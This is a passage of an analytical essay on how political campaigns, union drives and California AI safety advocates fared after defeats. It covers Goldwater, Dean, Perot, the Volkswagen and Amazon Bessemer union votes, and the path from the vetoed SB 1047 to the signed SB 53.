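Reagan was the Goldwater campaign's most important recruit. He was a fading actor who toured California giving speeches as the state co-chairman of Citizens for Goldwater-Miller, according to the history blog CONELRAD. A week before the election he gave a speech on national television that raised money for Goldwater and made Reagan a favorite of conservatives. Henry Salvatori and Holmes Tuttle, two wealthy Californians who had supported Goldwater, then helped persuade him to run for governor, and he won in 1966.

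Several of Goldwater's officials also later worked for Reagan. F. Clifton White, who had organized the drive to nominate Goldwater, ran Reagan's late bid for the 1968 nomination. Charles Lichenstein, Goldwater's research director, became a diplomat at the United Nations under Reagan. The American Conservative Union paid for its own ads supporting Reagan in the 1976 primaries. But Goldwater and many other leading conservatives supported Nixon in 1968, and Viguerie worked for one of Reagan's rivals in the 1980 primaries.

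The volunteers are harder to trace. Moriyama reports that four million people distributed literature and knocked on doors for Goldwater, reaching 12 million households. Many belonged to the John Birch Society, an anticommunist group known for conspiracy theories, and some of its members later became officers of Republican clubs in California. That put a few of the volunteers in a position to help Reagan, but we can infer little from it about what the millions of others did after the campaign.

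Despite these gains, the landslide weakened conservatives in Congress. After the 1964 election, Democrats held 295 of the 435 House seats and 68 of the 100 Senate seats. The next summer, Johnson signed into law Medicare, which provides health insurance for the elderly, and the Voting Rights Act, which protected Black voters in the South.

Goldwater's defeat probably mattered more for Medicare than for the Voting Rights Act. The Senate had passed a version of Medicare in September 1964, but it died in negotiations with the House, where Wilbur Mills, the chairman of the tax-writing committee, had long resisted it. Mills changed his position after the election gave supporters a much larger majority. The Voting Rights Act followed the police attack on marchers in Selma, Alabama, and most Republicans in both chambers voted for it, so it could well have passed with a smaller Democratic majority.

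Republicans won back 47 House seats in 1966 but did not repeal laws such as Medicare. Reagan had recorded a speech against a forerunner of Medicare in 1961, yet he left the program in place as president. A more moderate Republican would probably also have lost to Johnson, who had taken office after John F. Kennedy's assassination less than a year before the election. But a moderate might have lost by less and saved some of the House seats Republicans lost in 1964. Nominating Goldwater therefore helped conservatives who mainly wanted to control their party but hurt those who mainly wanted to stop Medicare.

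### Dean's staff and software

Dean's campaign signed up more than half a million supporters and raised over $20 million online, mostly in small donations. Daniel Kreiss, a communication scholar, interviewed more than 60 political staffers to find out what happened to the campaign's methods. He writes in *Taking Our Country Back* that a group of technically skilled people met on the campaign, then founded consulting firms and training organizations and joined other Democratic campaigns.

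*Wiring the Party* (Kreiss, 2011), a paper adapted from the book, traces the history of the campaign's software. As the campaign was ending, four members of Dean's internet team started a firm called Blue State Digital. Their first client was Democracy for America, the organization Dean formed from his campaign. Democracy for America owned the campaign's tools for planning events, raising money and connecting supporters, and it gave the firm the rights to them in return for maintenance. This let the founders legally build on their own earlier work. The original tools needed rebuilding because they were a patchwork, and staff had to use several passwords to reach different databases. The new version kept all the data in one place and let supporters create their own fundraising pages. The firm licensed it to other Democratic groups, and any improvement that one client paid for went to all of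 them.

In February 2005 Dean became chairman of the Democratic National Committee. He brought in two of Blue State Digital's founders, Ben Self to run technology and Joe Rospars to run online fundraising and organizing. The party then paid the firm for a more advanced version of its tools, called PartyBuilder. Hardly anyone used it in the 2006 midterm elections. But in early 2007 it became the basis of MyBarackObama.com, the site where Obama's supporters raised money and organized events, and Rospars became Obama's new media director. Mother Jones' *Meet Obama's Digital Gurus* (2012) called the firm Dean's "lasting political legacy."

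Dean's campaign contributed less to the party's new voter database. Before 2004 each state party kept its own records, and canvassers' notes often sat in boxes because nobody entered them into a computer. Self knew the problem from his work on Dean's data. But the party chose software that two consultants had built in Iowa in 2002 for the successful re-election campaigns of a governor and a senator.

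It also took a second defeat for the Democratic Party to invest in Dean's methods. *Prototype Politics* (Kreiss, 2016) identifies the turning point as John Kerry's loss to George W. Bush in November 2004. Kreiss argues that parties invest in new methods after losing an election they think they should have won, and that they look for a campaign to copy, as Democrats did with Dean's. When John McCain lost in 2008, Republicans decided that the economy had made defeat almost unavoidable, and they changed little until Mitt Romney lost four years later. If Kerry had won, Dean's staff would have had the same skills but far fewer customers. The antislavery lawyer Salmon Chase had similarly needed a new party to adopt his losing arguments.

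Obama's victory is weak evidence of how much these tools helped. Nearly all the Democratic candidates in 2008 could use the party's voter database, and Bill Richardson and Tom Vilsack, who both lost, also benefited from the investment in PartyBuilder. Good software helped Obama turn enthusiasm into money and volunteers, but it cannot explain why he inspired more enthusiasm than they did.

### How many people came back?

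Kreiss and two graduate students, Scott Brennen and Christopher Jasinski, tried to count the people who carried such skills from one campaign to another. They searched federal spending records and a website on campaign staff for everyone who had worked in technology, digital media, data or analytics on a presidential campaign from 2004 to 2012, including the primaries. They then used LinkedIn to trace these people's careers. They found 629 people, of whom 507 had worked for Democrats and 123 for Republicans, with one person in both groups.

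By May 2014, the Democrats among them had founded 67 firms and other organizations, and the Republicans had founded 15. An earlier count, in Good Authority's *The Democratic advantage in digital, data, and analytics isn't going away easily* (2015), was 75 and 19. Thirteen people from Dean's campaign and that of Wesley Clark, a retired general who also lost the 2004 nomination, founded 18 of these organizations. Democrats were only slightly more likely than Republicans to become founders (13 percent versus 11 percent). They founded more firms mainly because Democratic campaigns had hired four times as many people.

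The figures for the general-election campaigns also allow a comparison of winners and losers.

| Campaign | Result | Technology staff | Had earlier campaign work | Founded an organization by May 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bush 2004 | Won | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Kerry 2004 | Lost | 34 | 5 | 7 |
| Obama 2008 | Won | 131 | 14 | 15 |
| McCain 2008 | Lost | 15 | 5 | 2 |
| Obama 2012 | Won | 342 | 72 | 24 |
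| Romney 2012 | Lost | 87 | 22 | 3 |

Staff from losing campaigns were not reliably more likely to become founders. After 2012, 7 percent of Obama's technology staff became founders, compared with 3 percent of Romney's. Kerry's staff had the highest rate among the larger groups, at 21 percent, but they had eight more years than the 2012 staff to do so.

Few people returned to campaign work. Only 14 of the 131 people on Obama's 2008 technology staff had worked on a campaign before, though a few experienced people can still have a lot of influence if they are in charge, as Rospars was. The data exclude field organizers, who may return more often, and anyone the researchers could not find online. Kreiss and Adams (2019), in *Navigating the brogrammers and the boys' club*, later extended the data to 995 people and the 2016 election to study how campaigns hired women.

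Dean's supporters seem to have stayed more active than these staff figures suggest. Pew Research Center's *The Dean Activists* (2005) surveyed 11,568 people from the campaign's database between September and December 2004, seven to ten months after he dropped out. Dean's was the first presidential campaign for 42 percent of them. Two-thirds had since given money to Kerry, and 45 percent were still in touch with someone they had met through the campaign. Dean was their top choice for the 2008 nomination, followed by Obama, who was then newly elected to the Senate.

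These figures are probably too high for Dean's supporters as a whole. Democracy for America sent the invitations by email, and people who had lost interest were less likely to answer. Nearly all of the activists also strongly disapproved of Bush, so many would have helped Kerry even if Dean had never run.

### Perot's volunteers

Ross Perot's supporters stayed active too, but much of their work went to another party. Perot, a Texas billionaire, ran for president as an independent in 1992 and won 19 percent of the vote, after volunteers put him on the ballot in all 50 states. In *Perot and Reform Party Activist Studies*, Stone and Rapoport surveyed people who had called his toll-free number that year, then surveyed them again after the 1994 congressional elections.

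In 1992, 12 percent of Perot's callers had worked for a Democratic House candidate and 10 percent for a Republican. Two years later, the figures were 21 and 31 percent. The share of callers who voted Democratic for the House fell from 54 to 37 percent, and Republicans won the chamber for the first time in 40 years. Some increase in activity was likely in a year without a presidential race, and regular activists in both parties also did more. But neither party gained an advantage among those regular activists, while Perot's callers moved sharply toward the Republicans. The callers had preferred Bill Clinton to the Republican president, George H. W. Bush, in 1992, so the shift was not simply Republicans returning to their party.

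The Republicans had worked to win over Perot's supporters. Their 1994 platform, the Contract with America, promised votes on a balanced-budget amendment and congressional term limits, which both appealed to these voters, and Perot himself urged people to give the party a chance. His own organization, United We Stand America, was "clearly faltering" by 1995, according to The New Republic's *The Third Rail*. He replaced it with the Reform Party and won 8 percent of the vote in 1996. By then, Rapoport and Stone found, the new party was so close to the Republicans ideologically that it had little to distinguish it.

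Rapoport and Stone argue in *Three's a Crowd* that American third parties usually follow this path, with one sensational election and then a disappointment, because a major party absorbs their supporters. Some of Perot's volunteers had also come from the major parties. According to *A Report of the 1992 Presidential Election*, more than a third of the callers had earlier been active for a major party's presidential candidate. Losing supporters to a major party ruined Perot's chances of building his own, but those who cared mainly about the federal deficit gained a stronger ally in Congress.

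### Who owned the lists, and how long they lasted

Viguerie could copy the names of Goldwater's donors because they were in public files. Federal law still requires campaigns to disclose their donors, but since the 1970s it has barred anyone from using the individual names in those reports to ask for money or business. A campaign may rent or sell its own list, so a successor now needs the losing campaign's cooperation to get it.

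That cooperation is not automatic, even within a party. When Rospars arrived at the DNC in 2005, he had no access to the email list of Kerry, the party's 2004 nominee. He signed up more than 400,000 supporters that year without it. In 1965 the Republican Party could not get the money left in the treasury of Citizens for Goldwater-Miller. The Ripon Society (1965), a group of moderate Republicans, reported that Goldwater's campaign manager, Denison Kitchel, used $150,000 of it to start the Free Society Association, which he predicted would have 500,000 members. The party's chairman regarded the association as a rival.

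The Democrats' voter database avoided this problem by contract. Each state party kept legal ownership of its records and decided which candidates could use them. In return for sharing the records, it got national money to clean and store them. Kreiss reports that 45 states signed up within six months. Candidates for every office then entered their canvassing results into the same state file, so the next Democrat on the ballot could use what a losing campaign had learned about a voter.

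Even a list with a clear owner goes out of date. About a fifth of Americans moved house each year in the 1960s. If a fifth of Viguerie's 12,500 addresses had become outdated each year, he would have had 10,000 usable ones after a year, about 5,100 after four and only about 550 by 1978. Donors probably moved less often than other people, and some would have had mail forwarded, so this overstates the loss. But the original names cannot have sustained the business for long. Gifts from those donors paid for letters that brought in new ones, and Viguerie's staff were still adding and deleting names every day in 1978.

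Software and technical knowledge can age even faster. Obama's 2008 victory message on Twitter was shared 157 times in the following days, while his 2012 victory photograph was shared more than 800,000 times. Michael Slaby, who held senior technology posts in both campaigns, told Kreiss that repeating 2008 was clearly not an option. His team could still use experience from 2008, some of which remained because the party kept people employed between elections. Eleven of the 2008 technology staff worked for the party or its organizing arm during the 2010 midterms and then joined the 2012 campaign.

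Keeping such people costs money in years when few donors are paying attention, and Kreiss found that both parties struggled to do it. Dean had paid for organizers in every state. In May 2026 the DNC (2026) published a review of the party's problems but warned that it could not verify the author's claims. The author listed "reductions in support and training for our state parties" among the causes.

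## Repeated union votes at Volkswagen and Amazon

Some American workplaces have voted on the same union more than once, which makes it easier to see how a defeat affected later organizing. Workers at Volkswagen's assembly plant in Chattanooga, Tennessee, rejected the United Auto Workers (UAW) in 2014 and 2019, then joined it in 2024. Workers at an Amazon warehouse in Bessemer, Alabama, rejected the Retail, Wholesale and Department Store Union (RWDSU) by a wide margin in 2021, and the union did not win a rerun in 2022. Both unions called the first vote themselves and could have delayed it.

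| Vote | For the union | Against | Share in favor | Eligible workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen, February 2014 | 626 | 712 | 46.8% | About 1,550 |
| Volkswagen, June 2019 | 776 | 833 | 48.2% | About 1,700 |
| Volkswagen, April 2024 | 2,628 | 985 | 72.7% | 4,326 |
| Mercedes, Alabama, May 2024 | 2,045 | 2,642 | 43.6% | 5,075 |
| Amazon Bessemer, 2021 | 738 | 1,798 | 29.1% | About 5,800 |
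| Amazon Bessemer, 2022 | 875 | 993 | 46.8% | About 6,100 |

The Bessemer counts leave out ballots that either side challenged. There were 505 of these in 2021 (Abril, 2021, *Amazon warehouse workers in Alabama vote against unionizing*) and 416 in 2022.

### The twelve-month bar

To get an election, a union must give the National Labor Relations Board signed cards from at least 30 percent of the workers it wants to represent. If it loses, federal law bars another election among the same workers for twelve months. The bar applies only after a valid election, so the board can order an earlier rerun if it finds that the employer's misconduct affected the result. A union that expects to lose can withdraw its request, but if it withdraws late in the process, it normally has to wait six months before trying again.

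The bar on new elections had little practical effect in Chattanooga. The UAW could have sought another vote in February 2015 but waited until 2019, and then almost five more years before the next one. The bigger problem after a loss is that organizers have to start again with workers who have seen the union beaten. Unions win about 70 percent of first elections but less than half of reruns, according to The Real News Network. That gap exaggerates the damage from losing, because reruns happen only where a union has already lost, and many of those workplaces were difficult to organize from the start.

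### Chattanooga between the votes

In 2014 Volkswagen agreed to stay neutral and let organizers speak inside the plant, but Tennessee politicians led the opposition. During the voting, Senator Bob Corker said he had assurances that the company would build a new SUV in Chattanooga if workers rejected the union. The UAW also had little to offer, because it had accepted lower pay for new hires in Detroit, who earned about as much as Volkswagen's workers did without a union.

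The union stayed in town after losing, and that summer it set up Local 42, a branch that workers could join without a contract. Volkswagen later let the branch's officers meet regularly with managers. In December 2015 a group of about 160 maintenance workers voted 108 to 44 to join the UAW. Volkswagen refused to bargain with such a small group, and in 2019 the union stopped trying to represent it separately so it could seek another vote of the whole plant. By then the UAW had a local branch, a list of supporters and five years' experience at the plant, yet its share of the vote was only 1.4 points higher than in the first plant-wide vote.

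The UAW's opponents had also prepared for the 2019 vote at Volkswagen. The company still called itself neutral, but it brought back a popular former plant chief, who told workers he preferred to deal with them directly. Tennessee's governor came to the plant to argue against the union. Meanwhile, federal prosecutors were convicting UAW officials who had taken money from Fiat Chrysler executives.

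By 2024 the plant was building an electric SUV and had more than twice as many eligible workers as in 2019. Even if everyone who voted in 2019 had stayed and voted again, at least 2,004 of the 3,613 votes in 2024, or 55 percent, came from people who had not voted in the 2019 defeat. A few veterans remained, such as Yolanda Peoples, an assembly worker who went through all three votes and helped organize the last one. They could tell new colleagues what to expect.

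The organizers also had a new method, which the organizer and labor scholar Jane McAlevey described in *Learning the Right Lessons From the UAW Loss in Alabama* (2024). Workers would announce their campaign once 30 percent had signed union cards, rally with the union's president at 50 percent, and demand recognition at 70 percent. Workers in Chattanooga passed 30 percent in December 2023 and asked for an election in March 2024, with what the union called a supermajority.

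### Why the union won in 2024

The most obvious explanation for the win is the UAW's new leadership and the raises it won elsewhere. In March 2023 Shawn Fain narrowly won the union's first direct election for president, promising to end corruption and concessions. That fall the union struck General Motors, Ford and Stellantis and won raises of 25 percent over about four and a half years. Volkswagen then raised its production workers' pay by 11 percent, to a top base wage of $32.40 an hour, Fortune (2024) reported, while top production workers at GM earned $36. For a full-time worker in Chattanooga, the difference was about $7,500 a year.

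The timing fits this explanation better than its main rivals. National approval of unions rose 11 points in Gallup's polling between 2014 and 2019, but the UAW's share of the vote in Chattanooga barely changed. Approval then rose only 3 points between 2019 and 2023. Volkswagen had also shown relative restraint before. The change in the workforce is harder to rule out, because thousands of people joined the plant in the same years that the union changed its leaders. Newer workers may have been more willing to vote yes regardless of what happened in Detroit.

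Four weeks later, only 44 percent of voters at the Mercedes plant in Vance, Alabama, chose to join the union, although workers there had seen the same strike and heard from the same union president. The strike gains and new leadership were therefore not enough by themselves. Mercedes fought much harder than Volkswagen had. By McAlevey's account, Alabama's governor joined the campaign against the union, and a pastor and the state's most famous football coach walked through the factory. The company also raised pay, abolished a lower wage tier and replaced an unpopular chief executive. McAlevey credits a neutrality agreement for Volkswagen's milder behavior. But Volkswagen had also been officially neutral when the union lost there earlier, so the UAW probably needed both a restrained employer and a contract worth having.

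Another difference is that Volkswagen's workers had voted on the UAW twice before and Mercedes workers never had. The 2019 result makes it unlikely that this mattered much, since the UAW had gained so little from its first defeat. The losses more plausibly helped by leaving the union with a local branch and some experienced workers, who were ready when the strike made membership attractive. But the UAW might have found such people quickly anyway, and two defeats and a decade were a lot to go through for them.

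McAlevey also thought the union's winning streak had made it careless. She wrote that at Mercedes it abandoned its own thresholds and trusted momentum from Detroit and Chattanooga. It published a poster with photographs of 700 supporters, when 55 percent of the workforce would have been nearly 2,800. The organizing committee reportedly covered 90 percent of departments, but she thought it contained enthusiastic activists instead of the people their coworkers most respected.

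Volkswagen's workers waited almost two years for a contract. They authorized a strike in October 2025, according to AutoInformed. In February 2026 they ratified a deal with 20 percent raises by a vote of 96 percent, according to the UAW's *Volkswagen Workers Make History, Ratify First Union Contract* (2026). The contract runs for four years. In October 2026 UAW members re-elected Shawn Fain as president with 68 percent of the vote, according to Labor Notes' *UAW President Shawn Fain Wins Reelection Victory* (2026).

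### McAlevey's case against the Bessemer campaign

Workers at Amazon's Bessemer warehouse contacted the RWDSU in the summer of 2020, a few months after the warehouse opened. On 20 November the union asked for an election among 1,500 workers. Amazon, which was hiring rapidly, replied that there were about 5,800. The union hurriedly collected more cards and accepted the larger number. Ballots went out in February 2021.

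On the day the board announced the result, McAlevey published a long criticism of the campaign, *Blowout in Bessemer*, in The Nation. Her central complaint was that the union had never run a structure test, a small public action that shows whether support is real before a vote is called. Workers might sign a petition promising to vote yes, or let the union print their photographs on a poster. Organizers repeat the test privately until a majority has joined in, and only then publish the names or faces. This gives organizers an accurate count and shows nervous workers that most of their colleagues are on their side. Union authorization cards are a weaker signal because some people sign them only to get a vote. McAlevey wrote "Game over" in response to the union's communications director, who told her that the union had avoided public actions to protect workers from dismissal.

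In *Jane McAlevey on the Union Defeat at Amazon*, McAlevey told Henwood (2021) that she had learned to request an election only after 75 percent of workers had signed cards, because the employer's campaign will reduce support by 20 to 25 points. By her figures, the RWDSU had 2,000 cards in December, or 34 percent. She thought the organizers should then have told the workers' committee that they could not win and withdrawn the request.

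McAlevey found other warning signs. Paid staff and outside supporters met workers at the warehouse gate, where Amazon could watch, instead of visiting them at home. The union answered Amazon's attacks on dues by saying that nobody in Alabama had to pay them, when it should have explained what dues were for. Local community groups told her that the union first contacted them as late as February. She concluded that the union probably should not have gone ahead and had led workers on what organizers call a "death march." She wrote that some people feel so beaten after a heavily publicized defeat that they give up for good.

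McAlevey goes further than Alinsky's advice to start with winnable fights by offering a way to identify them. Organizers can use a structure test to estimate w, the chance of winning now in the earlier rule, before they commit to a fight. She believed that w was close to zero in Bessemer and that a loss would reduce the chance of winning later. If she was right, no version of the rule favors fighting there.

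McAlevey's evidence on the second point came from a Smithfield pork plant in North Carolina, where workers won a union on their third attempt after 16 years. She had studied the case for her dissertation and thought that good organizing could have won the first vote, though people often tell the story as a triumph of persistence. Smithfield's campaign in the first vote was so brutal that workers remembered it in the rerun, which she called "a total disaster." Before the third vote, the union secured an agreement that restrained the company. But some workers Smithfield had fired turned down settlements, took their old jobs back and organized again, so the defeats had not destroyed everything the union had built.

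### The replies from Bessemer

Joshua Brewer, the lead organizer, told Feliz Leon in *Inside the Alabama Amazon Union Drive* that the union had cards from more than half of the larger workforce. Logan (2021), in *Crushing Unions, by Any Means Necessary*, puts the number at about 3,000. McAlevey's lower figure may be older, since the union kept collecting cards until late December. But the higher figure supports her argument. Brewer thought about 1,100 people had voted yes, including challenged ballots. If 3,000 had signed cards, nearly two-thirds of them left the warehouse, didn't vote or voted no, which is the kind of weakness a structure test should reveal.

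Brewer defended the timing by pointing to turnover. He estimated that about 100 workers left every week, so the union was losing supporters while it organized. *It'll Take a Movement* (Jaffe, 2021) describes the quick vote as a calculated risk for that reason. Even so, the union could probably have waited a little. About 600 workers would have left in six more weeks, and if half of them had signed cards, the union would have lost 300 cards. Logan reports that organizers were collecting up to 100 cards a day. Brewer conceded that holding the petition for two to six weeks might have helped. He also said that the workers on the committee had wanted to vote and that the pandemic had made home visits dangerous for a small staff.

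Logan's more basic objection is that the RWDSU lost because of what Amazon did, and that critics who blame tactics are comforting themselves with the idea that a better-run campaign would have won. Amazon brought in 29 of its own specialists and held thousands of mandatory meetings. It also had the postal service install a mailbox outside the warehouse, then put up a tent around it with campaign slogans. The labor board later found that the mailbox had tainted the election. McAlevey agreed that workers would have won under fair rules, but she asked whether a union that knows the rules are unfair should call a vote anyway. Logan's evidence of Amazon's strength makes calling one harder to justify.

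The campaign's defenders therefore relied heavily on what it had built. Brewer said the union now knew Amazon's methods and had lost no committee members. Stuart Appelbaum, the RWDSU's president, told Jaffe the campaign was the biggest class ever held on how American unions form and how employers stop them. About 1,000 people from elsewhere had contacted the union. Logan adds that unions were cooperating more closely on Amazon and that foundations were giving more to worker centers. Barry (2021) said in *Organizing Amazon in Bessemer* that no organizing campaign is ever really a failure, a claim that no result could contradict. McAlevey dismissed most such talk as "spin" and pointed out that Amazon workers elsewhere had been organizing before anyone heard of Bessemer.

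If the Bessemer campaign helped Amazon workers elsewhere, it most plausibly did so on Staten Island, New York, where they voted 2,654 to 2,131 for an independent union in April 2022. The union's leader, Christian Smalls, had visited Bessemer during the first campaign. But Amazon had fired him in 2020 after he spoke out about safety, so he already had a reason to organize. Amazon also brought experience from Bessemer. Logan reports that one of its consultants there was already working on the Staten Island campaign when he testified about the Alabama vote. The Staten Island union won on its first attempt but still has no contract. In April 2026 the labor board ruled that Amazon had illegally refused to bargain, a decision that lets the company challenge the election in court, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Can Contest NYC Union in Court After NLRB Decision* (2026).

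### The Bessemer rerun

In November 2021, the board ordered a second vote. The Real News Network reported that this time the RWDSU visited homes, with as many as 150 people knocking on doors at once. Workers wore union T-shirts on the same days and gave managers petitions about pay and breaks, actions close to the structure tests McAlevey had recommended. Some challenged Amazon's consultants in the mandatory meetings until, they said, the company stopped holding them.

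Workers World's *Organizing drive at Amazon in Alabama has ‘more momentum’* reported that two leaders of the first campaign, Jennifer Bates and Darryl Richardson, were still involved. In These Times' *Alabama Amazon Workers May Get Another Crack at a Union* reported Appelbaum's statement that the committee had grown. Amazon had also adapted. Richardson said the company had moved him to a job that kept him standing in one place, which made it harder to talk to people.

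The union estimated that a little more than half of the workforce had been there for the first vote. If supporters left at the same rate as everyone else, only about 400 to 600 of the 2021 yes voters still worked there. The RWDSU had to find hundreds of new supporters just to match its earlier total.

The union's share of the counted vote rose from 29 percent to 47 percent, mostly because the no vote fell by 805. The yes vote rose by only 137. Including challenged ballots, turnout dropped from about 52 percent to about 37 percent. If Brewer was right that the true yes vote in 2021 was around 1,100, support may hardly have grown. Still, the union did well to hold its vote with so many new workers while Amazon's vote shrank. Better organizing may have helped, but so may the relocation of the mailbox, which stayed on Amazon's property although the union wanted it removed. The vote counts don't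 show how much either contributed.

The 416 challenged ballots could have changed the outcome, but the dispute over them did not lead to a union victory. In November 2024 a judge found that Amazon had committed six violations, including threats to close the warehouse, and ordered a third vote, according to WBHM's *Amazon workers in Alabama will have third labor union vote*. Amazon said it would appeal, and the union contested the order because it left out extra protections the union wanted, NPR Illinois (2024) reported. As of late 2026, no third vote had been reported, and the warehouse had no recognized union.

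The long delay has probably hurt the union more than the twelve-month bar would have. If half the workforce had continued to leave each year, only about 4 percent of those employed in March 2022 would still be there. The share is probably higher, because people who have stayed for years are less likely to quit. Even so, most voters in a third election would have little or no experience of the earlier two.

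### Explaining a defeat

The sociologist Kim Voss studied a much larger collapse, that of the Knights of Labor, which organized skilled and unskilled workers together. The Knights had more than 700,000 members in 1886 and about 100,000 four years later. In work published in the 1990s, Voss traced much of the decline to employers, who formed associations to break the Knights' strikes and local branches. But she argued that the defeats did lasting damage because the Knights had no "fortifying myth," a convincing story that explained them and gave members a reason to stay. Many concluded that broad unions could not work, and the craft unions that replaced the Knights mostly organized skilled workers. British activists who suffered similar losses a few years later had socialist ideas that made defeat look like a temporary setback in a longer struggle.

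Her comparison covers only a few movements, and the British government also did more to restrain employers, so the stories may have mattered less than she thought. The mechanism is still plausible, and Moyer's despairing antinuclear activists behaved much as it would lead us to expect. It also suggests a better answer for Brewer to give McAlevey than the claim that Bessemer was nearly a victory. He gave the committee a reason to stay together by telling workers that Amazon had cheated and that they could vote again, and the labor board's decision later supported him.

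But people can unite around an explanation for a defeat and still learn the wrong lesson from it. McAlevey complained that after Smithfield, people in the labor movement decided that big campaigns in the South were impossible without many years and millions of dollars in legal fees, a belief that explained the defeats without faulting the organizing. The explanation "Amazon cheated" carries the same risk, because Amazon could cheat again. After the Mercedes loss, Fain told workers that he had always learned from losing elections and that what mattered was how they used the experience. McAlevey quoted him with approval, then listed what the union should do differently.

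## California's vetoed AI safety bill and the law that followed

AI safety advocates in California got a law one year after their defeat, while Volkswagen's workers in Chattanooga waited about five years after each of theirs before the whole plant voted again. On 29 September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed Senate Bill 1047, which would have regulated the most powerful AI models. On 29 September 2025, he signed Senate Bill 53, written by the same San Francisco state senator, Scott Wiener. No other defeat in AI policy was followed by success so quickly. But the second bill demanded much less than the first, and Newsom himself did much to bring it about.

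### What SB 1047 would have required

The bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations at a cost above $100 million, and expensive modified versions of them. It was meant to prevent "critical harms," such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have required developers to protect a model against theft, be able to shut it down completely, and write a safety plan explaining how they would test for danger, all before training began. Before release, they would have had to run those tests, keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat them, and take reasonable care to prevent critical harm. The bill would have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. It also would have required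 developers to hire an outside auditor every year and report safety incidents to the state attorney general within 72 hours.

The bill would have let the attorney general sue a developer for damages, ask a court to order it to stop, and seek a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or 30 percent for a repeat violation. Companies that rent out large computing clusters would have had to check who was buying enough capacity to train a covered model. The bill would also have created a nine-member state board and a plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers.

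SB 1047 would have changed the law less than this list suggests. Kohler and Klaus (2024) point out in *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance* that ordinary injury law already requires AI developers to take reasonable care. The bill would have spelled out what that meant for the largest models and let the state act against a company that refused to test them.

### The campaign and the veto

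SB 1047 had three sponsors, the term in California for outside groups that help develop and promote a bill: the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit; Encode Justice, a youth organization; and Economic Security California Action, a progressive group that wanted CalCompute. Elon Musk and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA also backed the bill, and the AI company Anthropic came to view it favorably after Wiener amended it. OpenAI, Google, Meta, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, opposed it. According to the San Francisco Public Press, 165 companies and organizations registered opposition. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, published an account of the fight based on anonymous sources among the supporters.

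Opponents dismissed the feared harms as fantasies and said the bill would drive away investment, cripple developers who share their models openly, and intrude on national security, a federal responsibility. Supporters replied that the bill mostly wrote into law what the large companies had already promised to do.

The public seemed to agree with the supporters. After opponents released a poll with hostile wording, people from both sides agreed on a neutral description of the bill, and Californians polled with that wording favored the bill by 62 percent to 25. The Senate first passed the bill 32 to 1, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024). After the industry campaign, the final votes were 48 to 16 in the Assembly and 30 to 9 in the Senate, according to Wikipedia's article on the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence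 Models Act*.

In his veto message, Newsom agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. He objected that the bill regulated only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it applied whether or not a system was used in a risky setting. He wanted rules based on evidence about where the technology was heading.

Alexander thought the first objection was insincere, because nobody had opposed the bill for sparing small models. He suspected that Ron Conway, an investor and Newsom donor who had lobbied against the bill, had influenced the governor. Nothing proves that Conway changed Newsom's mind. But the law that Newsom signed a year later puts its main duties on even fewer companies, so SB 1047's narrow reach was probably not his real objection. The new law also dropped the duty to prevent harm, the part of SB 1047 that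 the industry had fought hardest.

### From the working group to SB 53

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he promised to develop better rules. Alexander suggested the promise was insincere, comparing it to O. J. Simpson's vow to find the real killer. Newsom appointed a working group led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Li had published an article against the bill and founded a company backed by Andreessen Horowitz.

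Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025, long before the group had finished. That spring's version, described in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53* (2025), contained only the two least disputed parts of the old bill, whistleblower protection and CalCompute. The committee received no opposition in time for its hearing. The Senate passed the bill 37 to 0 in May, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025).

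The working group published its final report on 17 June. The group endorsed no particular bill but recommended that developers report dangerous incidents and disclose how they manage risks, that outsiders evaluate their models, and that the law protect whistleblowers. It also warned against repeating the history of the tobacco industry, which hid what it knew about smoking. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* noted the irony that the recommendations mostly matched what Newsom had vetoed, apart from legal liability.

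Three weeks later Wiener rewrote SB 53 around the report, and he credited the governor's experts in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. The July version required published safety plans, incident reports and, from 2030, independent audits. In early September, after talks that included the governor's office, AI companies, advocacy groups and academics, Wiener accepted many cuts. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), the amendments removed the audits, lowered the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and raised the revenue threshold for the main duties from $100 million a year to $500 million.

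The Assembly passed the bill 59 to 7 on 12 September, and the Senate agreed to the changes the next day, 29 to 8, almost the same margin as its final vote for SB 1047. The legislature had passed a much stronger bill a year earlier, so most of these concessions served to win the governor's signature.

### What the second bill won and gave up

| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
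| Who has the main duties | Developers of models above 10^26 operations and $100 million in training cost | Developers above 10^26 operations with more than $500 million in yearly revenue |
| Liability | Must take reasonable care to prevent critical harm; the state can sue for damages | No new liability for harm |
| Shutdown | Must be able to shut down every copy it controls | No requirement |
| Audits | Yearly, by an outside auditor, from 2026 | None |
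| Safety plan | Published with redactions; the attorney general can read the full text | Published with redactions; the company keeps the full text for five years |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours, including events that only raise the risk of critical harm | Within 15 days, mostly for events that have caused harm; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Whistleblowers | Employees, contractors and unpaid advisers | Employees who work on the risk of safety incidents |
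| Maximum penalty | 10 percent of the cost of training computation, then 30 percent | $1 million per violation |
| CalCompute | Planned, if the state provides money | The same |

A covered model under SB 1047 cost at least $100 million to train, so the maximum penalty would have been at least $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one. The San Francisco Public Press calculated that SB 53's maximum penalty comes to $20,000 a life in a disaster that kills 50 people. That comparison is unfair because the penalty is for a company's failure to publish, report or follow its plan. People injured by an AI system can still sue under ordinary law.

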